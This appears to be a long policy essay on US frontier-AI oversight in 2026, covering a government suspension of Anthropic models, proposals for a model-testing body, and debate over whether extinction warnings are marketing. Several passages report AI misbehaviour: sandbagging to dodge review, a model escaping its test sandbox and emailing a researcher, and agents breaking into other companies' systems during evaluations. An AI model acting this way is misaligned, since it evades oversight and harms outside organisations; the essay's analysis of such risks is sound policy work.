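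Anthropic went further. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This would give the government more power than the June order did, and Anthropic supported it even though the government had just taken away its best product. The 18 days make it easy to see why Anthropic wanted a statutory process. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public that month, and investors now had to consider that the government could take away its main product in an evening by sending a letter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every internal tool that depended on the models and to work out which foreign employees could reach them.

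A 30-day review delays a company by 30 days, which it can plan for. An improvised restriction might last a week or a year, and may depend on whether the president likes the chief executive. Biogen made a similar calculation when it chose Cambridge, which had rules, over towns that had none. But the industry was not united. Musk and Zuckerberg had talked to Trump just before he dropped even the voluntary version, and the government had not yet blocked a model from either of their companies.

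The June order gave the companies only part of what they wanted. It included nothing like the published guidance that seemed to speed up medical device approvals in Stern's study. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so developers cannot run it themselves and fix their models in advance. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public test of hacking ability could help hackers. But officials could publish the general threshold, the deadline for a decision and a route of appeal without revealing the questions. By July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was proposing to hand much of the testing to an industry-funded body.

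It was also unclear how voluntary the review was. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, a White House official denied having approved it and said "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official cited the June order's licensing clause, which says only that nothing in its own section authorises a mandatory licence. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department claimed one of those powers when it wrote to Anthropic.

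Kessler was more direct with the House committee. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the order.

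## July and August 2026: the proposal for an industry-funded body to test models

The 18-day suspension of Fable 5 made AI companies want a procedure they could plan around. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which asked the United States to create a standards body to test the most capable models before their public release. AI companies would pay most of the cost and the federal government would oversee the work. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration and rival companies, and he wanted the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

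### How the body would work

Hassabis modeled his proposal on FINRA, which polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He wanted the body to have a large budget because testers would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power. In his essay, he promised board seats for independent technical experts and open-source developers but didn't say how many. He told Axios that the board would have a majority of independent members, alongside people from industry and government.

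The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Models below them would be exempt, and Hassabis expected this exemption to cover start-ups and universities. Benchmarks would catch the cheap but dangerous models that, in Newsom's view, SB 1047 would have missed. But a developer cannot be sure whether the rules apply to a model until after training it, and a company could try to avoid review by training its model to do badly on the tests, though Hassabis expected companies to want the frontier label for its prestige.

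Testers would measure whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, make biological weapons or do other serious damage. They would also look for signs that it deceives its users or tries to get round its safety limits, and check that its written reasoning stays readable to humans. The AI companies would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own secret "held-out" tests, because a company that knows the questions can train a model to answer them, even unintentionally. The score is then a poor measure of what else the model can do. Hassabis suggested revising the tests every three months at first.

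At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. That change would turn the body from a voluntary service into a licensing agency. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies "if deemed necessary". Hassabis did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, whether a company could refuse to take part, or what evidence would show that the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

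### Three other designs and a Chinese alternative

Within a day or so, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Altman and Musk had all welcomed the plan. Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall", TechCentral reported. Two months earlier, he had spoken to Trump shortly before the president dropped a voluntary review. But several people who wanted a new body had different ideas of what it should be.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Which models | Power over a release |
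|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Those above capability thresholds | None at first; later, models would have to pass |
| Amodei, June | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Those above a threshold of computing power | The government could block or reverse it |
| Altman, July | An international forum led by the United States | Not specified | None specified, though members who broke the rules could lose access to the technology |
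| Treasury plan, reported in July | An independent regulator reporting to the SEC | The leading models; details undecided | Undecided |

Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes and wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Testing would be compulsory from the start and would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his plan, the government could block a release only over those risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had neither protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that under OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Amodei's, the evaluator could not block a release.

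Altman described his proposed international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. Governments and independent experts would agree on standards and assess risks there, and countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. He cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) identified enforcement as the open question, since outsiders can inspect an aircraft far more easily than a training run inside a data centre. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also focused on enforcement. He said that a standard nobody has to follow is "only a suggestion", and that the financial bodies people cite as precedents worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences.

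The Treasury's plan was the closest to Hassabis's, but the public knew little about it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Trump's chief of staff was reviewing it, according to a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the plan would let Wall Street and Silicon Valley help set the standards. They did not explain who would pay or what the SEC would do. The SEC's expertise is in financial markets, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

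In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Chinese officials have presented it mainly as a way to share AI more widely, especially with poorer countries, and not as a laboratory for testing models before release. After the American companies promoted their ideas to world leaders in June 2026, China again called for a body open to every country instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

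This offer has some appeal for countries that use advanced AI without building it. TechCentral, a South African publication, observed that Hassabis's framework gave African governments no say in which models would reach their markets. Neither side could bind the other's companies. An American body could deny a Chinese developer access to American customers, but it could not stop the developer from publishing a model's weights in Shanghai for anyone to download.

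### "DMV for AI"

David Sacks, who still advised Trump from outside the White House, became the proposal's best-known opponent. On the All-In podcast in July, he listed conditions under which a self-regulatory body could work, according to a summary of All-In's *Can the AI Industry Regulate Itself?* (2026). By August he was calling the idea a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly supports him, quotes the passage at length.

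Sacks said the "self" in self-regulation was a "fig leaf", because the body would answer to the government and approve models before release. He predicted a queue for tests that would slow American companies "horribly". He thought the body would grow to resemble the FDA or the FAA, which he said take years to approve new products. He argued that China would then win the AI race and that the biggest American companies would capture the regulator.

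He was right about the fig leaf, at least for the final stage of Hassabis's plan, because a compulsory test before release amounts to licensing, whoever employs the testers. Most of the years attributed to the FDA go on laboratory work and clinical trials. The agency's review of the results usually takes about a year or less, and a 30-day test of a finished model is much closer to that review than to the whole process.

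Amodei's essay supports Sacks's argument better than the comparison with motor vehicle departments does. Amodei complains that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline and warns that a flood of AI-designed drugs would jam it. He also admits that Anthropic's voluntary safety rules have suffered from the problem that critics expect of a regulator. When the company fixed a list of requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing. A company can rewrite its list in a week, but a regulator usually can't. The gene-splicing rules, for example, stayed frozen for thirty months.

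Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but it only shows that regulation need not ruin an industry. Whether a particular body would cause long delays depends on how many models it must test and how many testers it has.

### How long the queue would be

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives a rough answer. The average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. This applies to models in a testing laboratory as well as to customers in a bank.

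Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each submit a model every two months, which makes three submissions a month. If each review takes one team 30 days, a testing body would need three teams to keep up. With only two, it would finish two reviews a month, and the backlog would grow by one model a month. After a year, twelve models would be waiting, and the next model submitted would wait about six months for its test to begin.

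Three teams could keep up only if submissions came at regular intervals. Developers often release models in clusters, and a team that is idle in a quiet week cannot recover the time in a busy one. If submissions arrived at random, a fourth team would cut the average wait before testing to about eight days, and a fifth to about two. The body could therefore become as slow as a motor vehicle department, but in this example having five teams instead of two would prevent that.

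Companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing could easily afford the extra teams, and drug companies already pay for FDA reviewers in this way. Hiring may be harder for an AI body, because most of the people who can test frontier models already work for the companies that build them. Hassabis did not say what would happen in the compulsory stage if the testers missed their 30-day deadline. If an AI law had no binding deadline, as the drug law had none after 1962, reviews could become much longer without lawmakers voting to extend them.

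Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI systems, estimates that the median time a model holds the lead is about seven weeks. Even if a review finished on time, its 30 days would equal roughly 60% of that period. If every leading model came out 30 days late, each would still have its seven weeks before the next arrived, but customers would get each one a month later. A developer would lose ground to a rival only if the rival skipped the review or got through it faster, so companies have more reason to fear uneven treatment than the delay itself.

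### The race with China

Chinese developers are the rivals most likely to skip the review. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, Sacks said in June that the United States was only "six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. By that estimate, a 30-day review would use up between a ninth and a sixth of American companies' lead.

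They would lose it only once, though, because the developer could carry on training the next model while the testers examined the current one. Every release would come a month late, but the delays would not add up. In the example with two teams, however, the growing backlog would add a six-month wait after a year, enough to wipe out the lead on Sacks's lower estimate. His argument about China therefore depends heavily on his argument about queues.

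Two days after Hassabis published his plan, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled more expensive American systems. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push to approve models in advance. But Moonshot built Kimi K3 while American review was still voluntary and only weeks old, so the review cannot explain how China caught up. The release is better evidence that the American lead was small. If so, even short delays would matter more. The release also weakens the safety case for a purely American rule, because holding back an American model does not protect anyone from a similar Chinese model that is free to download.

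Testing models shortly before release, as Hassabis proposed, would limit the delay but leave a gap in the protection, because a company could already be using the model internally. That July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Tests just before launch would not prevent a break-in that happens while the developer is still evaluating the model. Amodei's plan would at least have required companies to report such incidents promptly. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition the same month asking the US government to create tools for slowing AI development.

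### Small laboratories and open models

Daniel Jeffries, a technology writer and former executive at Stability AI, which is known for open image models, objects that rules like these would hurt small laboratories and open models. Complying has a fixed cost, and a start-up would also find it harder than a big company to survive a month without income from a new product.

Hassabis's exemption deals with most of this, as the one in Altman's 2023 proposal did. But it depends on the model's capability rather than the developer's wealth, so a small laboratory that built a frontier model cheaply would face the full review just as it became a serious competitor. The body could reduce this disadvantage by charging fees in proportion to revenue, as FINRA partly does with brokers, and by giving every developer the same deadline.

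Open models pose a harder problem. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the body to fix dangerous flaws found after release, but they cannot fix copies that other people have already downloaded. Cautious officials would therefore demand more of an open model, as they would under Altman's licence, and its developer would be right to see this as unequal treatment. The developer would also be competing with Chinese laboratories that publish their weights without asking an American body.

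The heads of large companies disagreed about how much this mattered. On 24 July Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that open models help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and he recruited Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open models. Three days later Amodei asked for compulsory testing and tighter controls on the chips that Chinese developers need, but did not support a complete ban on open models. Each man's position suited his business, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

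The companies could still capture the body even with the exemption. They would pay for it, help write its first tests and supply many of the people qualified to work there. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the plan, as Stigler's theory would predict if the plan protected established firms. But they had also just watched the government switch off a competitor's best product without warning, which could also explain their support. The details of the design would show which explanation was better.

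### Advice on the design

Nine days after Hassabis's essay, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy tried to supply those details in a Council on Foreign Relations article, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, Tabassi had advised the government's standards institute on AI, and Duffy ran an AI programme at a think tank. They accepted that a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable but warned that a bad design might fail at its first crisis.

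They worried most about industry funding, which they compared to the way credit-rating agencies were paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The comparison fits some versions of the proposal better than others. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, but a developer could not shop around if there were only one standards body. Amodei's option of several private evaluators carries more of this risk, unless the government assigns or pays them.

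To protect the standards from the companies, Nguyen and his colleagues recommended splitting up the work. AI companies would not fund the people who define what "safe" means, but they could pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering association. This would answer much of the objection about capture, and it would cost little because writing standards takes far less computing power than testing frontier models. But it would conflict with Hassabis's idea of a single body that writes the tests and runs them.

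They raised other problems that FINRA has never faced. A report showing how a model could help someone attack a power grid would itself be a national security secret, and a body with early access to every company's best model would be a prime target for foreign spies. If the body classified everything, it might become a branch of the intelligence services and lose public trust. Allies would hesitate to accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of world standards. Its tests would also leave out effects on jobs, privacy and inequality, much as the scientists at Asilomar had concentrated on accidental release. Finally, developers keep changing their models after launch, so test results can go out of date.

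Another weakness of voluntary review is that outsiders see only what a company chooses to show them. Access currently depends on confidentiality agreements that companies negotiate for each release, so an evaluator that may lose access to the next model has a reason to be lenient with the current one. The specialists wanted guaranteed access for that reason, and Congress could grant it well before deciding whether the body should have the power to block anything.

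Hassabis's tests would probably have found the flaw in Fable earlier or led to an orderly repair, but they would not have ruled out another suspension. His plan did not remove the Commerce Department's claimed power to order a sudden suspension by letter. Companies that wanted predictability also needed Congress to limit that power.

### What happened with FINRA

FINRA has done well at routine supervision. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and over 600,000 brokers, and can expel them from the business. It also runs BrokerCheck, a free website where customers can look up a broker's disciplinary record.

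FINRA made these records public, but many advisers with a history of misconduct still worked with customers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used the records in "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019) and found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did were back in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

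FINRA's worst failures involved cases at the limits of its authority. Allen Stanford ran a $7 billion fraud by selling certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given the organisation credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not pursue the warnings properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates counted as securities. An AI body allowed to examine only models about to go on sale could similarly fail to pursue warnings about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. But the SEC, a government agency with broader powers, also neglected warnings about Stanford, so replacing a private body with a public one would not have been enough.

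FINRA's legal position weakened in 2024, when a federal appeals court ruled that it probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private organisation may not use government power without supervision. A standards body for AI would face the same challenge the first time it blocked a model. Its decisions would probably have to go through an agency able to overrule them, which would take time and give the president's appointees a say.

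### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may be a better model for AI than the one Hassabis chose. American power companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realised that another accident at any plant could close every plant. The standard study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and tells the other companies' chief executives the result, so a chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face his peers. The industry's insurer also uses the grades to set premiums. The public does not see the reports, which encourages staff to speak openly but prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

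Plants improved greatly, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. INPO was not the only cause, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its rules over the same period and operators were gaining experience.

The commission's power also seems to have made INPO more effective. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the company to change. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its managers were the problem, and the top two executives soon left. But inspectors from both bodies missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid.

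As with nuclear power, a disaster caused by one AI company could lead Congress to restrict them all. But American power companies in the 1980s mostly had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by helping a neighbour run a safer reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let each other's engineers inspect their models. An AI industry body would need independent inspectors, and the history of Peach Bottom suggests it would also need a regulator with the power to shut down operations.

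### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

Supporters of Amodei's design can cite the safety record of American airlines, which went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025. The FAA shares the credit with manufacturers, pilots and accident investigators, but its record shows that compulsory certification can coexist with a large and innovative industry.

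The agency had too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorised employees of the manufacturers to do many of the checks on its behalf. Boeing employees were doing these checks when the company developed the 737 MAX. New software on the aircraft, called MCAS, could automatically push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not learn of the change. Bad sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

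Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled FAA officials about the 737 MAX. Congress had already given the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. Delegation failed partly because Boeing paid the people checking its aircraft, but also because the FAA no longer understood the aircraft well enough to know what to ask, and nobody made sure that a late design change led to a new assessment.

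AI regulators would start in a similar position, because most of the expertise is inside the companies, and their products change faster than aircraft. Amodei's private evaluators would be more independent than Boeing's employees, and Hassabis's secret tests would make the body less reliant on what developers choose to tell it. Both designs would still need a rule for how much a developer can change a model before it must be tested again. Hassabis asked companies to help fix flaws after release but did not say when a fix or upgrade would count as a new model.

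The crashes also damaged the FAA's standing abroad. Other countries had usually accepted its certificates without repeating all the work. After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and European regulators later insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Foreign governments that relied on an American AI body could stop trusting it just as quickly.

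## Autumn 2026: are extinction warnings a sales pitch?

Critics have suspected AI companies of using warnings as advertising since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Two events in 2026 revived the suspicion. In April Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public, and in September one of its researchers resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone.

### A withheld model and a resignation

Anthropic limited Mythos to a handful of trusted organisations, as The Straits Times reported in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. The company also disclosed that the model had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off system for testing, and emailed a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, called this "a cute detail" in a worrying set of disclosures. They wanted workers and watchdogs to have a say,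 as well as the big companies Anthropic had warned.

The story was good publicity. It made Mythos sound brilliant and slightly funny, and the restricted release gave other companies a reason to envy those with access. But Anthropic's main claim was about hacking. The organisations with access could test that claim by checking whether the model found real flaws in their software, but nobody can test a prediction of human extinction that way.

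Jacob Coxon moved the argument to extinction on 8 September, when he announced on X that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had spent three years doing research, were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

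The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July gave people new reasons to listen to the warnings. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Coxon expected people to accuse him of advertising and wrote that his warning was not "a marketing stunt". Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

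### Four versions of the charge

People who call the warnings marketing make several different claims. The most familiar is that a warning advertises the product's power. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Seymour's Jacobin article makes the same charge in its title, *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*. Serazio thought a warning could be both true and an advertisement, whatever the speaker intended, and he did not accuse anyone of lying. His reason was that investors who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars needed to believe that AI would be extraordinary.

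Other critics say the warnings distract people from present harm. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, takes this view, and so does Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team. In an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Shoker complained that the companies were talking about extinction again while armies already used AI systems to kill people. Survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against the claim that the warnings distract people, at least for the public.

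In David Sacks's version of the argument, fear leads to rules that protect the biggest companies. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thinks the companies can get much of that protection without a law. He told the Associated Press that investors and chipmakers see a company with a reputation for safety as the safest bet, so it gets money and computing power that smaller competitors can't.

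Landau-Taylor (2025) argues in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that people who warn about AI have sped up its development, whatever their motives, by convincing ambitious people that it would be supremely powerful. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, met its founder at an event held by an institute that was trying to make AI safe. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI months later. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about safety. Landau-Taylor says he raised this danger with leaders of the movement in 2013, and they agreed that they might make things worse.

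He is right about these connections, but they don't show how much the warnings sped up the arrival of advanced AI. A university team in Toronto set off the current boom in 2012 with a program that recognised images. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. Neither advance depended on warnings about extinction, and Google, Microsoft and Meta had the money to pursue both. The warnings may have affected who leads the industry more than how fast it moves. Landau-Taylor also predicted that a government convinced of AI's power would develop it for its armed forces instead of stopping it. The Straits Times mentions media reports that American forces have since used Anthropic's technology in Venezuela and Iran, but they would probably have wanted useful software even without the warnings.

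### Alexander's reply and the survey of researchers

On 15 October, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander called the charges of advertising, distraction and capture all "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that experts outside the big companies were just as worried as those inside, that company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

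His main evidence about outside experts is a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The group asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (as worded in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The question therefore includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

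Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, describes its method. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, well before either company's stock market plans.

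The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. The study of the public event shows how large this effect can be. Before a discussion of AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the question and gave a mean of 50.5%, three times the figure for researchers in 2023, though people who choose to spend an evening on the subject are an extreme case. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the group's efforts to reduce this bias and says the 2023 response rate was 15%, compared with 4% for a larger survey of AI researchers. But the rate had fallen to 10% by 2024.

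Alexander's argument could hold even with a lot of nonresponse bias. If only a quarter of the people who didn't reply would have put the chance at 10% or more, about half the share among those who did, then about 28% of everyone invited would hold that view. That would be roughly 5,500 researchers, most of them academics with no AI company to promote.

However, the survey doesn't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. The big AI companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts used, so their staff are probably underrepresented, and Alexander gives no separate figure for them. He doesn't need one to answer the charge that companies invented the danger, because he only has to show that many people without the companies' financial interests also believe in it.

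The companies' recent publicity can't fully explain why researchers fear extinction. When AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016, years before ChatGPT, the median researcher already gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome such as extinction. A sceptic could still reply that academics gain when people think their field is important, and professional pride may well play a part.

The survey is much better evidence of sincerity than of risk. Researchers thought there was an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions sound almost identical, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled forecast. Their opinions on policy may be firmer. More than half of those in a November 2026 survey favoured slowing or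 stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Alexander is less careful with individual scientists. He counts Geoffrey Hinton as an expert without ties to a big company, although Hinton worked for Google until 2023. He also points out that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is an argument from motive, which he objects to when critics use it against Anthropic.

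### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander's second argument is stronger. He links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei and others debated how to prevent a disaster from superintelligent AI. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, so it is unlikely that he invented the danger to help sell shares in 2026.

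In July 2017 Amodei told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he worked mainly on safety at OpenAI. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley later told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win. Amodei already worked at an AI laboratory, so this is weaker evidence than the 2013 discussion, but OpenAI was still a non-profit with nothing to sell.

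Sam Altman also gave his warning early, saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", a remark quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. He added that there would be great companies in the meantime. He evidently saw no conflict between fearing the technology and making money from it, and he helped to found OpenAI that December.

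A person can hold a belief for years and still choose a profitable moment to talk about it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after filing confidential papers for its IPO. Critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", and the timing looked suspicious. But Anthropic or its chief executive also gave prominent warnings in April, July and September, so almost any filing date would have fallen within a few weeks of one.

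The companies' requests are better evidence of self-interest than the timing of their statements. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told the Associated Press that the companies wanted to design their own audits and choose the auditors, and weren't calling for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for a firm that evaluates AI models, so he has a stake in the answer too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and advised Coxon before his resignation, thought the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's desire for action. Even a sincere executive could easily do this, because people tend to prefer solutions that leave them in charge.

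### Cheap warnings and costly ones

Alexander also points to people who risked large sums of money to speak out. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic before its IPO.

The calculation in the table shows why the cost matters. It uses invented numbers for 200 people who work at AI companies, of whom 100 sincerely fear a catastrophe and 100 don't.

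| What a person does | Sincere people who do it | Insincere people who do it | Chance that someone who does it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a warning that helps the company | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Resigns in protest and gives up millions | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Keeps the job | 90 | 99 | 48% |

In this example, a given person has a 50% chance of being sincere before anyone acts. A profitable warning raises that chance only slightly, because nearly everyone has a reason to give one. It is therefore not proof of bad faith, though critics often treat it that way. Resigning at a personal loss is much stronger evidence of sincerity, because hardly any insincere people do it, even though few sincere people do either.

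Resigning can also bring rewards, such as fame or a job with a campaign group. If these led five of the insincere people to resign, rather than one, the chance that someone who resigned was sincere would fall from 91% to 67%.

Staying at an AI laboratory shows little about whether an employee's warnings are sincere. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former laboratory employees, published by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced it. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory paid her. Palisade admitted that it had found its interviewees through its own contacts, so the interviews don't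 show how common such views are.

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence of his own sincerity, but it doesn't prove the sincerity of Amodei or Altman, who stayed and whom he accused of acting irresponsibly. However, Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. He knew many of them and was attacking their conduct, so he had little reason to flatter them. Albergotti, a technology editor with no stake in Anthropic's reputation, likewise judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

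### What the warnings cost, and what the companies did

Alexander's claim that a marketing plot would be stupid has since gained support, because executives' warnings are now being used against their companies in court. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them developing dangerous models. CBS News reports that the groups used executives' own statements to argue that the companies knew they could not control their products. They cited Altman's remark from 2015 and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI would go disastrously wrong.

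Some listeners reacted with disgust. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, Newport said the companies were building tools they themselves called weapons, "and now they're bragging about it". He also mentioned Gary Marcus's call for a boycott of OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer products.

Still, companies make foolish plans, and they may not have expected these costs. Investors were not put off either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest IPO on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Bloomberg had put the company's value at $965 billion in June, so it rose by more than half during the months when the warnings were loudest. But Anthropic was also one of the fastest-growing start-ups in history, and that growth is a simpler explanation for the higher valuation.

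Actions that cost the companies money deserve more weight than their words. In September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, and a spokeswoman mentioned this when the Associated Press asked what AI companies stood to gain from their warnings. The pause must have been expensive. But OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems, so even executives who didn't fear extinction would have had good reason to stop training, to avoid a lawsuit. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be if they had no other reason to stop.

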